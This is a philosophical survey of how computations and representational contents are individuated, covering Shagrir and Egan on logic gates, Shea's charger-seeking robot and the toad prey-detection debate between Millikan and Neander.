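Shagrir thinks that the contents of a device's states help to select its computation. He argues that a device can implement several computations at once, but a theory of how it performs a given task uses only some of them, usually one, so something has to select the relevant computation. Contents can do this, but the device's internal physical properties can't, because they are the same whichever computation we choose.

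Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, directs the argument at Egan, who treats worldly content as a "gloss" on a computational explanation. His example is a gate like the two-voltage one above, connected to a robot arm with touch sensors on the left and right of its gripping surface. In one wiring, a sensor sends a high voltage when something touches it, and a high output moves the arm, so touching either side moves the arm. In the other wiring, a touched sensor sends a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm. If something touches only the left side, the gate receives one low and one high input and sends a high voltage, so the arm stays still. The arm moves only if something touches both sides.

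It seems natural to explain the arm's movements by OR in the first wiring and by AND in the second, though the gate is the same in both. Shagrir attributes the difference to the contents, since high voltages represent pressure in one wiring and low voltages represent it in the other.

Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the relevant external facts are "straightforwardly causal". They concern how voltages affect the arm's behaviour, not what represents what. She thinks that once we specify how the gate behaves under different input voltages, no indeterminacy remains for content to resolve.

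Egan seems right that a wiring diagram is enough to explain when the arm moves. It's less clear that the diagram makes the gate an AND gate. In the second wiring, the arm moves when the left *and* right sides are touched, which is the same as saying that it stays still when the left *or* right side is untouched. The contents Shagrir assigns to the voltages leave the same choice open. If a low voltage stands for pressure, then a high voltage stands for its absence, and the gate combines absences by OR. To get AND, we have to decide that 1 goes with pressure rather than its absence. Someone explaining why the arm moves would naturally make that choice, but neither the wiring nor the contents require it.

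For the two-voltage gate, the choice between AND and OR may be only a matter of notation. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024) report that Piccinini takes this view. He calls relabelling "a purely observer-dependent maneuver" that doesn't change what a system can do. He thinks the harder problem is how to group the physical states.

Shagrir's argument is much stronger for the three-voltage gate. Suppose that low voltages represent apples, and that middle and high voltages both represent oranges. If we group the voltages by what they represent and label the higher group 1, the gate computes OR. If middle voltages represented apples instead, it would compute AND. Relabelling the groups can't turn one grouping into the other.

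Shagrir adds a new case to the debate about the visex and the audex, two physically identical components, one for seeing depth and the other for hearing sounds. Davies and Egan both assumed that the two share one formal structure. Shagrir imagines a cell in the visex that signals one kind of light below 5 millivolts and another kind above. In the audex, an identical cell signals one kind of sound below 2.5 millivolts and another kind above. The components could then differ in their computations as well as their contents.

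One might object that a gate responds only to voltages, not to what they represent. Shagrir agrees that contents don't change how the current flows, but he holds that they determine which physical differences count as differences in vehicle. Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, go further and argue that content can be causally relevant even though computations are insensitive to it.

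### Mechanistic accounts

Shagrir's case for content rests partly on ruling out other candidates, so a critic can look for one he missed or deny that anything needs selecting. On mechanistic accounts, a device's organisation and functions fix its computation, whatever its states represent. Piccinini writes in *Computation without Representation* that people may interpret a computation, but their interpretation is not part of what makes it the computation it is. In *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, he accepts that neuroscientists need to know what a neural system's inputs and outputs denote. But he thinks descriptions of what they denote are not "especially computational", because such descriptions can also fit systems that don't compute.

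Joe Dewhurst's version is the most austere. The three-voltage gate's table of voltages fixes its computational identity before anyone labels the voltages 0 or 1. This deals with both gates at once, but then an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would compute different things, as would two electrical gates that work at 0–10 volts and 50–100 volts. Dewhurst concedes that, taken to the extreme, the view might imply that no two systems are computationally equivalent. He suggests relying on experts to identify the relevant physical properties. Shagrir replies that once relevance to a task decides which properties count, AND or OR could be the relevant property, which is what he was arguing for.

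Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids the problem with hydraulics by replacing the voltages with arbitrary letters. The two-voltage gate emits *A* if either input is *A*, and *B* otherwise. A water-driven device could fit this profile too, and the choice between AND and OR disappears because the profile contains no truth values. The three-voltage gate's profile has three letters, so it is never computationally equivalent to a two-voltage gate. Coelho Mollo considers this the right result because the extra state makes the device more versatile.

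Shagrir objects with the example of a factory whose sensors all do their job by computing AND. The engineers discover that some respond differently to a third range of voltages, though this never affects the job. It would be strange to conclude that the sensors had been performing different computations all along. The problem is more pressing for brains. If one of Mary's neurons has three distinct levels and the matching neuron in Paul has two, a theory of vision should still be able to describe both neurons in the same way.

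Coelho Mollo can say that the sensors share a logical function without sharing a computation, which makes the dispute partly verbal. But when Marr explained edge detection in terms of a filter, he picked out one function that the cells compute and ignored whatever else their physical states could support. If the mechanistic notion of computation excludes explanations of this kind, much less of vision science is computational than Marr thought.

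Piccinini allows more of the surroundings, as far as the sense organs and muscles, to help determine which computation is performed. If only a high output moves an arm, then low and middle outputs belong together and the three-voltage gate computes AND. But suppose that a high output causes a large movement, a middle output a medium one, and a low output none. The gate then computes AND if a medium movement counts as staying still and OR if it counts as moving, so identifying the computation still requires a choice, now about how to group movements rather than voltages.

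Piccinini answers that computing systems usually perform their "maximal task", the one that uses all their distinct inputs and outputs. This would make the gate's computation the three-valued one. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf point out that the arithmetic unit in a computer's processor typically has more inputs than many of its tasks need. Evolution doesn't guarantee that organisms use every distinction their parts can make, either.

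### Functions in the environment

Fresco, Artiga and Wolf propose looking at what the device's effects do for the organism, but only when facts closer to the device don't settle which computation it performs. They imagine a plankton with two light receptors, each of which can register no light, dim light or bright light. The plankton drifts if both register no light, swims up if both register bright light, and moves sideways otherwise. Its circuit works just like the three-voltage gate.

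If natural selection favoured the circuit because it brought plankton up to food near the surface, only upward swimming matters, so dim light is grouped with no light and the circuit computes AND. If selection favoured it because it moved plankton away from crowds of competitors, either kind of swimming serves the purpose, so dim light is grouped with bright light and the circuit computes OR. If the circuit has both functions, it can perform both computations.

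The previous section found that a task usually allows several descriptions. That is less of a problem for this proposal here, because it only needs to divide three light levels into two groups. Dim light goes with no light whether the circuit is for reaching food, reaching the surface or avoiding starvation. But descriptions of the function won't always agree like this. Shagrir suggests a case in which a large arm movement reaches apples and a medium one reaches small apples. If the function is to get apples, it's unclear whether small ones count. The plankton example also assumes a natural way to sort movements into drifting, sideways and upward, without settling what makes a way of sorting natural.

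Fresco, Artiga and Wolf deny that function is just content under another name. Hearts and wings have functions without representing anything, and theories that base representation on function usually add a further condition, such as one part of the system sending signals for another to use. Someone who accepts Fresco, Artiga and Wolf's account can still believe that computing states have contents, but it would remove one of the main reasons for thinking that contents are needed to determine which computation is being performed.

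On this account, physical duplicates can perform different computations. Suppose some of the plankton migrate, and a later stage of processing stops exploiting the circuit's AND. The circuit then stops computing AND, though nothing in it has changed. Or suppose a later stage that exploits OR appears in one plankton by chance, while the same stage evolved in a physically identical plankton. Only the second plankton's circuit has the function of computing OR, at least until the new stage has contributed to the first one's fitness for some time. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf accept both results, but people who want computation to depend only on what a system can do now will find them hard to accept.

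### Is it a matter of perspective?

Content and function can also select different computations. In another of Shagrir's examples, a device represents oranges by middle and high voltages and apples by low ones, but its arm moves only when the voltage is high. OR helps to explain how the device sorts fruit, and AND helps to explain how the arm moves. Shagrir thinks content selects OR here because sorting fruit is the task to be explained, but someone could equally choose to explain the arm's movement.

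On perspectival accounts, the answer depends on which explanation we want. Shagrir (2006) claimed that being a computer at all is "a matter of perspective", but his 2001 argument doesn't need so strong a claim. There he pointed out that relativity to a task isn't relativity to an observer. Scientists can choose whether to study how the visual system extracts depth, but their choice doesn't make it extract depth. Likewise, it can be a fact both that the fruit device sorts by OR and that it moves its arm by AND.

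Another option is to leave the question unsettled. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe indeterminacy as a case where a system potentially computes several functions and there is "no fact of the matter" about which one it is actually computing. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf speculate that this could help a brain with limited resources, since one circuit could serve several purposes if different neighbours used different computations. They offer no evidence that brains do this widely.

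### The circle

Suppose someone says that a middle voltage represents oranges because of its role in computing OR. Asked why the device computes OR rather than AND, they answer that middle voltages, like high ones, represent oranges. This is circular, because if content fixes which computation the device performs, the computation can't by itself fix the content. The circularity is a serious problem for the view that a state's content comes only from its role in an algorithm, whether the algorithm runs in a brain or, as researchers often propose, in a trained network.

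Shagrir noticed this circularity in 2001. He ruled out defining content by a system's internal computational role, but left room for definitions that also mention causal relations to things outside the system. In 2022 he added that there is little evidence that computation helps explain content in non-semantic terms. His account avoids the circularity if content comes from something other than computation, but the obvious alternatives, correlation and task, are compatible with many different contents.

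To group the voltages, however, we only need to know whether middle and high stand for the same thing, not exactly what that thing is. Facts about the environment might settle this without settling whether the states are about oranges or round orange things. The computation those facts select could then help narrow down what other states are about. This wouldn't be circular, because each step would rely only on what earlier steps had settled.

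Mechanistic accounts avoid the circle more directly. If organisation and function fix the computation without content, a theory of content can use the computation. Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, recommends using purposes to help individuate computations, then building representation on computation. But a profile made of arbitrary letters is less useful to a theory of content, since it does not distinguish AND from OR, and that distinction could favour one content over another. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf's account can draw the distinction without content, but it requires accepting that a circuit's computation depends on its history.

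Perspectival accounts also avoid this problem, because on these accounts the computation depends on what someone wants to explain. But if content depends on the computation, then content depends on those interests too. If the fruit device emits a middle voltage in front of an apple, whether it has made a mistake could depend on whether someone is explaining its sorting or its arm. That may be acceptable for a robot, but it is harder to believe about an animal looking for food.

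The states between input and output are the hardest to deal with. Shagrir describes a device that implements two computations with the same inputs and outputs. One treats an internal state *p* as a single vehicle, and the other divides it into two, *p*₁ and *p*₂. The contents of the inputs and outputs don't determine which computation the device is performing. Shagrir's solution is to ask whether *p* carries one content or two, but then we can't use the algorithm to work out *p*'s content. Something else would have to determine whether *p* is one vehicle or two, such as whether any later stage uses the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂.

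## Can the algorithm and the task fix content together?

Perhaps a system's task and algorithm can together fix what its intermediate states are about. We learn little about those states from the task alone, but the algorithm could describe them. The algorithm leaves largely open how the states relate to the world, and the task could supply that relation.

### The information a system draws on

In *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, Peacocke (1986) proposed a level of explanation between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, which he called level 1.5. A description at this level identifies the information a system draws on to compute a function. Two systems can compute the same function while drawing on different information, so even a complete list of inputs and outputs doesn't settle what their states represent.

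Suppose three sets of scales on a stall all price cheese at $12 a kilo. The first uses a look-up table that pairs 100 grams with $1.20, 200 grams with $2.40, and so on up to two kilos. The second multiplies the weight by 12. The third multiplies the weight by 8, the wholesale price per kilo, and adds half as much again for profit. For a 500-gram piece, the first finds the entry $6, the second computes 0.5 × 12 = 6, and the third computes 0.5 × 8 = 4 and then 4 + 2 = 6. All three give the same prices, but only the third has a state that stands for what the stallholder paid for the cheese.

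Level 1.5 is less detailed than the algorithmic level. Scales that multiply by 12 in decimal and scales that do so in binary follow different procedures but use the same fact about the cheese. The information a system uses matters most when something changes. If the wholesale price rises to $10, the stallholder can correct the scales that use that price by changing one number, while the look-up table needs twenty new entries.

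You can't always tell from the procedure what its numbers stand for, though. A neighbouring stall might sell cheese at $8 a kilo before a 50% tax. Its scales could go through the same steps with the same numbers, but the intermediate 4 would stand for the price before tax. As with a cash register, the people who set up the scales decide what the 4 stands for. If a brain's intermediate states have contents, some relation between those states and the brain's surroundings presumably has to determine those contents.

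### A robot that finds its charger

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, tries to explain what a representation is about by how the system manages to perform its task. His theory covers the states involved in processes such as early vision and the control of movement, and sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious experience. He illustrates it with an imaginary robot that moves along a line to a power source.

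To add some numbers, suppose the robot is 30 centimetres along a workbench and the power source is at 80 centimetres. The robot has four internal states:

| State | How it arises | Value at 30 cm | Content, according to Shea |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | From a position sensor | 30 | The robot's position |
| *t* | Set when the robot last recharged | 80 | The location of a power source |
| δ | *t* − *r* | 50 | The distance to a power source |
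| *a* | One tenth of δ | 5 | The robot's velocity, in cm per second |

As the robot approaches the charger, δ shrinks and the robot slows until it stops at 80 centimetres. If someone moves the robot to the 90-centimetre mark, δ becomes −10 and the robot rolls back.

Shea's theory starts with a task function, which he defines without mentioning content. A task function has to be an outcome that the system produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. Reaching the charger qualifies because the robot gets there from anywhere on the bench, even after a push in the wrong direction. A ball that constantly shakes itself would also reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but Shea excludes this case because the ball doesn't respond to any input.

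The outcome also needs the right kind of history, or a designer who intended it. Natural selection may have favoured it, the system may have learned it from feedback, or it may have helped an organism to stay alive. In the robot's case, Shea supposes that *t* at first changes at random and that recharging fixes it at its current value. Once the robot happens upon the charger, it keeps going back there. (Shea also suggests that recharging could provide the necessary history just by keeping the robot running, but his definition allows this only for organisms, so the learning story is safer.)

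Next, the system's states must bear exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation. A state *F* carries information about a condition *G* if *P*(*G* | *F*) ≠ *P*(*G*), meaning that finding the system in *F* changes how likely *G* is. Shea adds that *F* must raise or lower the probability of *G* for a single reason across the relevant situations. He imagines a shade of green that indicates dangerous bacteria in meat and, for an unrelated reason, poison in leaves. Someone who learned to avoid green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right about the leaves only by luck.

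The other exploitable relation is structural correspondence. In a rat's hippocampus, the cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and Shea thinks the rat uses this pattern to work out short routes.

The system must then perform its task by an algorithm over these states. Each step has to be a real causal transition inside the system, and it has to make sense given how the states relate to the world. The robot's subtraction meets both conditions because the values of *r* and *t* physically produce the value of δ, and subtracting the robot's position from the charger's position gives the distance left to travel.

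A state's content is the condition whose relation to that state most directly explains how the system performs its task. When that relation is a correlation, Shea calls it "unmediated explanatory information". A correlation's role is only mediated if the explanation must also mention that the condition correlates with some other condition.

This rules out several candidates for the robot:

- *r* correlates with activity in the position sensor. But to explain how the robot reaches the charger, we would have to add that the sensor's activity correlates with the robot's position.
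- If a lamp at one end lights the bench, *r* also correlates with the brightness where the robot is, and *t* with the brightness at the charger. This explains the robot's success only if we add that brightness varies with position.
- *a* correlates with how fast the wheels turn, which is relevant only because turning the wheels moves the robot.

A state can represent something other than what it correlates with most strongly. The robot's position affects *r* only through the sensor, so *r* probably correlates more closely with the sensor's activity than with the position.

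Shea also offers a test for finding the content. We imagine strengthening or weakening each correlation and ask which change would make the most difference to success. Suppose *r* matches the robot's position 95% of the time. Raising that to 100% would get the robot to the charger more often. Making *r* match the brightness perfectly would help less, because brightness is only a rough guide to position. Shea treats the result as fallible evidence about the content, which the explanatory relation still determines.

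Some alternative contents remain. For this robot, the charger is the only place worth reaching, so *t* correlates equally well with the location of a power source and the location of something worth reaching. The two correlations explain the robot's success equally directly. Shea accepts that the content is indeterminate between the two, and thinks we should expect this of such a simple system.

The theory avoids the circle that computational indeterminacy created, in which the contents and the algorithm depend on each other. It starts from the task function and the correlations, which are facts about the robot whether or not its states have contents. We can then look for the combination of steps and correlations that explains how the robot performs its task, much as we solve a pair of equations for two unknowns. There may be more than one such combination.

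### A harder intermediate state

The robot's only intermediate state, δ, is easy to interpret, so a better test of the theory is ALCOVE, a small neural network that sorts objects into two categories. Shea supposes that training has given it the task of putting each object into box A or box B, just as training might give a language model the task of predicting words. ALCOVE's input nodes respond to features such as size and brightness, each node in the middle layer responds to one object, and the output nodes respond to the two categories.

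When the middle node for one of these objects becomes active, call it object 1, several things become more likely. Shea lists them from the strongest correlation to the weakest, with the last two equal:

1. The input nodes are in a certain pattern.
2. The object has the visible features of object 1.
3. It is object 1.
4. It has the visible features typical of category A.
5. It belongs to category A.
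6. It will go into box A.

Shea concludes that the middle node represents object 1, although two other correlations are stronger. On this interpretation, the network identifies an object from its features, then uses the object's identity to choose a category. If we said the middle node represented category A, we would give it the same content as the output node and miss a step that the network takes.

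He gives much less support for rejecting "the visible features of object 1", saying only that this reading would be less explanatory. He could add that object 1 is a member of category A, whereas having its features is at best a sign of membership.

The strengthening test doesn't show whether the network represents object 1 or category A. The network can mistake one object in category A for another and still put it into the right box, so a closer correlation with object 1 and a closer correlation with category A would improve the sorting equally. Shea has to choose between them by asking which contents better explain how the network performs its task.

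### What real vehicles add

Shea thinks we can explain more if contents have real vehicles, meaning particular internal states that carry them. A theorist could instead treat contents as a convenient summary of how a system behaves, without supposing that such states exist.

Which algorithm a system uses is then a matter of fact. A second robot might have a look-up table with a velocity for every centimetre of the bench, such as 5 at the 30-centimetre mark, 4 at the 40-centimetre mark and 0 at the charger. It would move just like the original, but it would have no state that stands for the charger's location or the distance to it.

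Neuroscientists sometimes look for such differences using model-based fMRI. For example, people in a scanner choose repeatedly between images, and the chance that each image brings a reward changes over time. The researchers list several algorithms that could produce the choices and work out what each would have to compute on every trial, such as the reward a person should expect. They then check which algorithm's quantities best match the changes in activity in different brain areas. Shea thinks this can provide reasonable evidence for one algorithm over another, though he notes that some of the method's assumptions still lack strong support.

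Real vehicles also lead us to expect errors to spread in a particular pattern. If a fault makes *r* 10 too high, the robot stops at 70 centimetres, where *r* is 80 and δ is 0, and both are wrong. If instead *r* works properly but the subtraction gives a result 10 too low, the robot again stops at 70 centimetres with δ at 0, but *r* is correctly 70. An error in *r* produces an error in δ because the robot computes δ from *r*, while an error in the subtraction leaves *r* accurate. A summary of the robot's behaviour would give us no reason to expect this difference, since the robot stops in the same place both times.

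Finally, real vehicles explain why the things a system can represent often change one at a time. An animal exploring a new area learns one location after another and keeps what it already knew. If someone moves the charger to 60 centimetres and the robot finds it there, only the setting of *t* has to change, whereas the robot with the look-up table would need a new velocity for every position on the bench.

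These are good reasons to believe in vehicles, but weaker evidence of what the vehicles are about. We could predict that the robot will stop 10 centimetres short without deciding whether *r* represents position or brightness. In a review of Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Calder and Lee were "somewhat unconvinced" that his theory alone establishes realism about representation. Shea infers the reality of vehicles from the explanatory value of their contents, and Calder and Lee think he needs to say more about when such an inference is sound.

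Shea doesn't think a system's internal workings alone determine which of its states count as the same representation. The letters "barn" mean a farm building in English and a child in Swedish, and readers of the two languages process them differently. In an animal's brain, the same firing pattern could represent a place when processed one way and an episode from the animal's past when processed another way.

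External facts matter too, because the task a system performs in its environment helps determine which internal differences are relevant. A state that counts as one vehicle for one task may count as several for another. Shea compares this with Shagrir's view that, in computation, facts outside a gate can help determine how to group its voltages.

Shea thinks this doesn't undermine the argument for real vehicles. The environment helps to determine which physical property to sort the states by, but any two states in the same group must still share whatever physical property makes the system process them alike.

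### Does content depend on success?

On Shea's theory, accurate representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Rupert (2021), in a commentary also called *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects that cognitive scientists try to explain patterns in behaviour that we wouldn't expect by chance, and that it usually doesn't matter whether a pattern counts as successful. Meteorologists explain both hurricanes and sunny days, but their theories don't depend on one being bad and the other good.

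Rupert gives several examples where success seems irrelevant. People who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it become more likely to say "lamp" when asked to name pieces of furniture. People refuse to eat fudge shaped like faeces even though they know it is fudge. Cognitive scientists would presumably explain both by appeal to representations, but it's hard to say what would count as success in either case.

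Shea cannot define success by a person's own goals without assuming what he wants to explain, because goals already have content. He could appeal to biological goals instead, but Rupert sees no straightforward route from goals like finding food and shelter to activities like doodling on the cover of a notebook.

A better defence is that individual brain operations have correct and incorrect outputs, even when the resulting behaviour serves no purpose. Rupert accepts that this might work for narrow operations such as comparing the images in the two eyes. He doubts that it extends to more complex behaviour, because brains are noisy and often combine many operations in the moment.

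The fudge example seems to involve beliefs, which Shea set aside. The "stamp" example is more relevant, but Shea could naturally reply that a state that registers the word "stamp" could get its content from years of successful reading and keep that content when it has an odd effect in a laboratory. Rupert anticipates this kind of reply. He points out that Shea treats two states as the same type only if the system processes them in the same way, and it may not do so in such different cases. This worry seems weak for "stamp", since the brief glimpse plausibly sets off much the same processing as ordinary reading. It is more serious when an illness changes how a person's brain uses a state.

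Rupert also points out that if an earthquake in a workshop happened to assemble an exact copy of the robot, on Shea's theory the copy's states would have no content until it had a suitable history of recharging, even though it would move to the charger just as the original does. Shea accepts this and considers it an improvement on theories that rely only on evolution, which would deny content to such a system however much it later learned. But a scientist could use the same account of *r*, *t* and δ to predict the copy's movements from the start, which seems to support Rupert.

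In *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, Sánchez objects more generally that it is hard to see how the historical and non-historical parts of Shea's theory complement each other. The new robot illustrates the problem because it has the correlations and the robust behaviour but lacks the history.

Shea answers that nothing yet makes it right for the new robot to stop at 80 centimetres and wrong to stop at 70. If a fault reset *t* to 70, we could equally say that the robot had failed to reach its goal or that it had acquired a new one. Rupert may be right that we could still explain the robot's movements. But if its states can misrepresent anything, they need a standard of accuracy, and anyone who denies that success provides it has to find another source.

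### Do explanatory interests choose the content?

In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) accepts most of Shea's theory but objects to its last step. The robot's *r* correlates with both position and brightness, and the robot exploits both correlations. The explanation that mentions position is simpler, and easier to follow once we have described the task as reaching a position. But Egan thinks that theorists' preference for simple, transparent explanations can't help determine what a state is about. Her own example is a frog that snaps at flies, but the argument applies equally to the robot.

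In the book, Shea had already denied that his theory makes content relative to anyone's interests. He bases content on causal explanations of how a system performs its task, and he takes the relations in those explanations to be objective, as scientists do. Egan agrees that the correlations are objective, but she objects that there are too many of them and that calling one "unmediated" doesn't pick out a difference in the world.

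She has a point about the word. If the robot uses the light to find its position, position affects *r* only through brightness, and brightness is the more direct cause. But the two correlations also differ in a way that doesn't depend on what theorists prefer. Suppose someone moves the lamp. The robot would still reach the charger if *r* somehow kept matching the robot's position, but it would stop in the wrong place if *r* kept matching the brightness instead. So matching the brightness helps the robot succeed only as long as brightness is a guide to position.

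Shea could use this difference to explain what "unmediated" means. That would answer Egan's charge about the robot, but it wouldn't help with ALCOVE, which sorts equally well whether we improve its middle node's correlation with object 1 or with category A. We still have an objective reason to reject "category A", because the network has distinct states for different objects in that category. It's harder to find such a reason for preferring "object 1" to "the visible features of object 1", so Egan's charge seems fair there.

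### How precisely can we specify the task?

These replies to Egan depend on the task being definite, but "reach the 80-centimetre mark", "reach the charger" and "get electricity" all describe the same trips. Shea answers that learning and natural selection are causal processes, and that only some properties of an outcome cause a system to repeat it. The robot's *t* became fixed because the robot got electricity, and the charger's colour played no part. This excludes many descriptions of the task but leaves both "reach a power source" and "reach something worth reaching", which is why *t* was indeterminate between them.

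A more varied history can make the task more specific. Monkeys and people have a number sense that lets them judge roughly how many things they see or hear. Suppose an animal learns to choose the larger of two collections across many kinds of object. According to Shea, its states represent number in general, because number explains its success in all those cases. If a fish had a similar mechanism that evolved only to help it follow the larger shoal, the mechanism's states might represent the number of fish.

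Other states in the same system can also narrow down what a state represents. Shea discusses an experiment in which animals see moving coloured dots and have to respond to the main colour in some trials and the main direction of motion in others. One dimension of activity in the prefrontal cortex registers colour. It could represent that most of the dots are red or that red is the predominant colour overall. The second could be true without the first if the red dots were fewer but larger. Another state registers which kind of trial it is, and its content is ambiguous in the same way, because the reward could depend on the colour of most dots or on the predominant colour. Shea points out that we have to interpret both states in the same way to explain the animal's choices. That leaves two acceptable interpretations of the whole system instead of four.

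Sometimes, though, the processes that give a system its task conflict. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. On Shea's theory, learning gives the rat the task of pressing the lever, although natural selection would not have favoured this because it does nothing for the rat's survival or reproduction. Suppose that a state in the rat's brain guides it to the lever, and that the state's content is something like "there is something worth getting over there". That content could be accurate by the standard set by learning but inaccurate by the standard set by evolution. Shea accepts that task functions can conflict, and says that explanations in terms of content are less valuable when they do.

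## What does a toad's prey-detecting neuron represent?

A toad will turn and snap at a strip of black cardboard that moves like a worm. Whether its brain has misrepresented the cardboard depends on what the neural state guiding the snap represents. The main answers, "food" and "wormlike moving thing", correspond roughly to two of Marr's levels. The first describes what the toad needs to find, and the second describes what its visual system detects to find it.

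### Recordings from the frog's optic nerve

The debate began with a study of frogs, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve while moving objects in front of the animal. They noted that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, but will leap at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, including a dangled scrap of meat.

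Earlier researchers had mostly tested the frog's eye with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues also used edges, shapes and things a frog might eat or flee from, and they found four main kinds of fibre. One kind responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fourth kind, which they called convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects:

- An object up to 3 degrees wide, a little under a centimetre on the dome, sets the fibre off. The response is largest when the object is about half as wide as the fibre's receptive field, the area in which it detects things.
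- If the field is 7 degrees wide, a dark square 8 degrees wide produces no response when it enters edge first, but a good one when it enters corner first.
- A colour photograph of grass and flowers produces no response when someone waves it in front of the frog. A fly-sized object moving across the photograph produces an excellent one, unless it is fixed to the photograph and moves with it.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but they also held that a fibre measures whatever quality excites it most. By that rule, a convexity detector measures roughly how small, dark, rounded and mobile a thing is, and a lead pellet can have as much of that quality as a bug. Their paper therefore supports both sides of the later dispute.

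### Toads and cardboard

The zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert defined the stimulus more precisely. *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes how experimenters moved black shapes around a toad at constant speed against a white background and counted how often the toad turned towards the shapes. Some shapes grew longer in the direction of travel, some grew longer across it, and some were squares that grew in both directions.

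Within limits, toads were more attracted to a shape the longer it was in the direction of travel, and less attracted the longer it was across that direction. The same strip is therefore a "worm" when it moves lengthwise and an "anti-worm" when it moves sideways. Toads show this preference after metamorphosis without any experience of catching prey. They snap at the leading end of a black strip on a white background. When a white strip moves on a black background, they snap at the trailing end and usually miss, apparently because they aim at where the light dims.

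None of the toad's retinal cells had the same preferences as the toad. The best match came from cells further along, in a part of the midbrain called the optic tectum. These T5.2 cells receive excitation from other tectal cells and inhibition from a neighbouring region, the pretectal thalamus, where some cells prefer large shapes or shapes extended across their path. Ewert describes recordings from T5.2 cells in toads that were free to move:

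- When a strip moved lengthwise, the cell's firing rate rose steeply, and the toad turned towards the strip just after the peak.
- When the strip moved sideways, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still.
- After the researchers destroyed part of the pretectal thalamus, the cell fired strongly for the sideways strip too, and the toad turned towards it.

Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells also makes a toad hunt when no prey is present. This is strong evidence that T5.2 activity is the vehicle, or an important part of it. Ewert thinks a small population of these cells works together with other types to produce each response. One cell alone would guide the tongue poorly, since its receptive field is about 25 degrees wide.

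### Food

Ruth Millikan's theory distinguishes the mechanism that produces a signal from the one that uses it. In the toad, the visual system produces the signal, and the motor system that controls turning and snapping uses it. Selection has given both systems functions. On her theory, the signal's content is the condition that must hold for the motor system to succeed in the way that explains why that system evolved.

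To apply this to the toad, we ask why snapping benefited the toad's ancestors on the occasions when it did. The explanation is that food was within reach. Gravity was also steady each time, but that is a background condition. According to Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, Millikan first gave the content of the frog's state as "edible bug" and later as "frog food". Shea's theory, which also takes the task into account, likewise includes being nutritious in what the frog represents.

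This approach rules out the pattern of light on the retina because, as Artiga points out in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the light makes no further difference to whether the snap succeeds once the signal has occurred. But Artiga thinks that too many candidates remain, because it helped that the food was nutritious, that it was free of poison and that it was small enough to catch. Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, also argues that the theory leaves content indeterminate. Millikan (2000), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, accepts that it is often unclear what selection has selected for, but holds that the unclarity is local and that most contents are determinate within fairly close limits. That seems a reasonable answer for the toad, since snapping at a pellet is a mistake on any of the remaining candidates.

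Karen Neander raised a harder problem, using male hoverflies, which chase females. Millikan says that the male's state represents a female hoverfly. But chasing an infertile female, or one that a bird was about to eat, never helped a male to reproduce. Millikan's reasoning therefore seems to imply that the state represents a "fertile female that will not be eaten soon", which biologists would not accept. Millikan replies that a detector has to be sensitive to recurring natural signs of what it represents, and that the male has no such signs of fertility to detect.

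Withrington thinks this reply fails because sensitivity, as Millikan understands it, is only correlation, and the detector did correlate with fertility on the occasions that mattered. Millikan could instead require that a detector distinguish fertile females from infertile ones before it can represent fertility. But a frog can't distinguish food from pellets, so the same requirement would rule out "frog food" as what the frog's detector represents.

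### A wormlike moving thing

Neander also bases content on selection, but looks at the mechanism that produces the signal. On her theory, T5.2 cells have the function of firing in response to certain things, and the content is the property of those things that causes the firing. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) illustrates this with a red earthworm that toads find distasteful. The worm sets off T5.2 cells and the toad goes after it, although it isn't toad prey. The cells respond to its shape and movement, whether or not it is good to eat.

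Neander originally described the content as "small dark moving thing". In her 2017 book she worked through the toad experiments in detail and changed it to a wormlike moving stimulus. Collier says this covers a rectangle moving along its longest axis, or a moving square with sides no longer than 43% of the width of the toad's snout.

Neander defends this content because of what it helps explain. She thinks an information-processing account of vision is mainly about how the visual system works, and only secondarily, if at all, about why it evolved. Toads with pretectal damage support her point. A healthy toad snaps at cardboard that moves lengthwise, and a damaged toad also snaps at cardboard that moves sideways. If the cells represent food, both toads make the same mistake, but if they represent wormlike things, only the damaged toad is wrong. The second description is more useful for studying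 what the damage did.

Egan (2022), in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, thinks Neander has won the argument against other function-based theories, but for reasons that don't support function-based theories. Researchers had to find out what T5.2 cells respond to before anyone could say what selection had tuned them to respond to. Egan argues that by then they had already explained how the toad recognises prey, and the cells' history added nothing to the explanation. Neander could answer that history makes the damaged circuit faulty rather than merely different. Egan thinks a computational theory can itself provide a standard for what counts as faulty, by specifying the function that the system computes.

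### Schulte's test

Philosophers' intuitions about frogs conflict, so in 2012 Peter Schulte proposed testing theories empirically, by whether the contents they assign fit our best scientific explanations of the animal's behavior. He argues that Millikan's theory fails this test because it wrongly omits being small, dark and moving from the content and wrongly includes being frog food.

The frog's behaviour supports Schulte. We can make a good guess about whether a frog will snap at something if we know that it is small, dark and moving, but not if we know only that it is food, because frogs ignore flies that keep still.

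Millikan's best reply is that a state's content need not match what sets it off. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimus that climb towards a red hilltop because they like red, and so avoid their predators, the snorfs. Millikan accepts that the state guiding them represents a snorf-free area, even though a kimu couldn't recognise a snorf. Similarly, on her view, a frog uses smallness and movement to detect food, and its state is about food.

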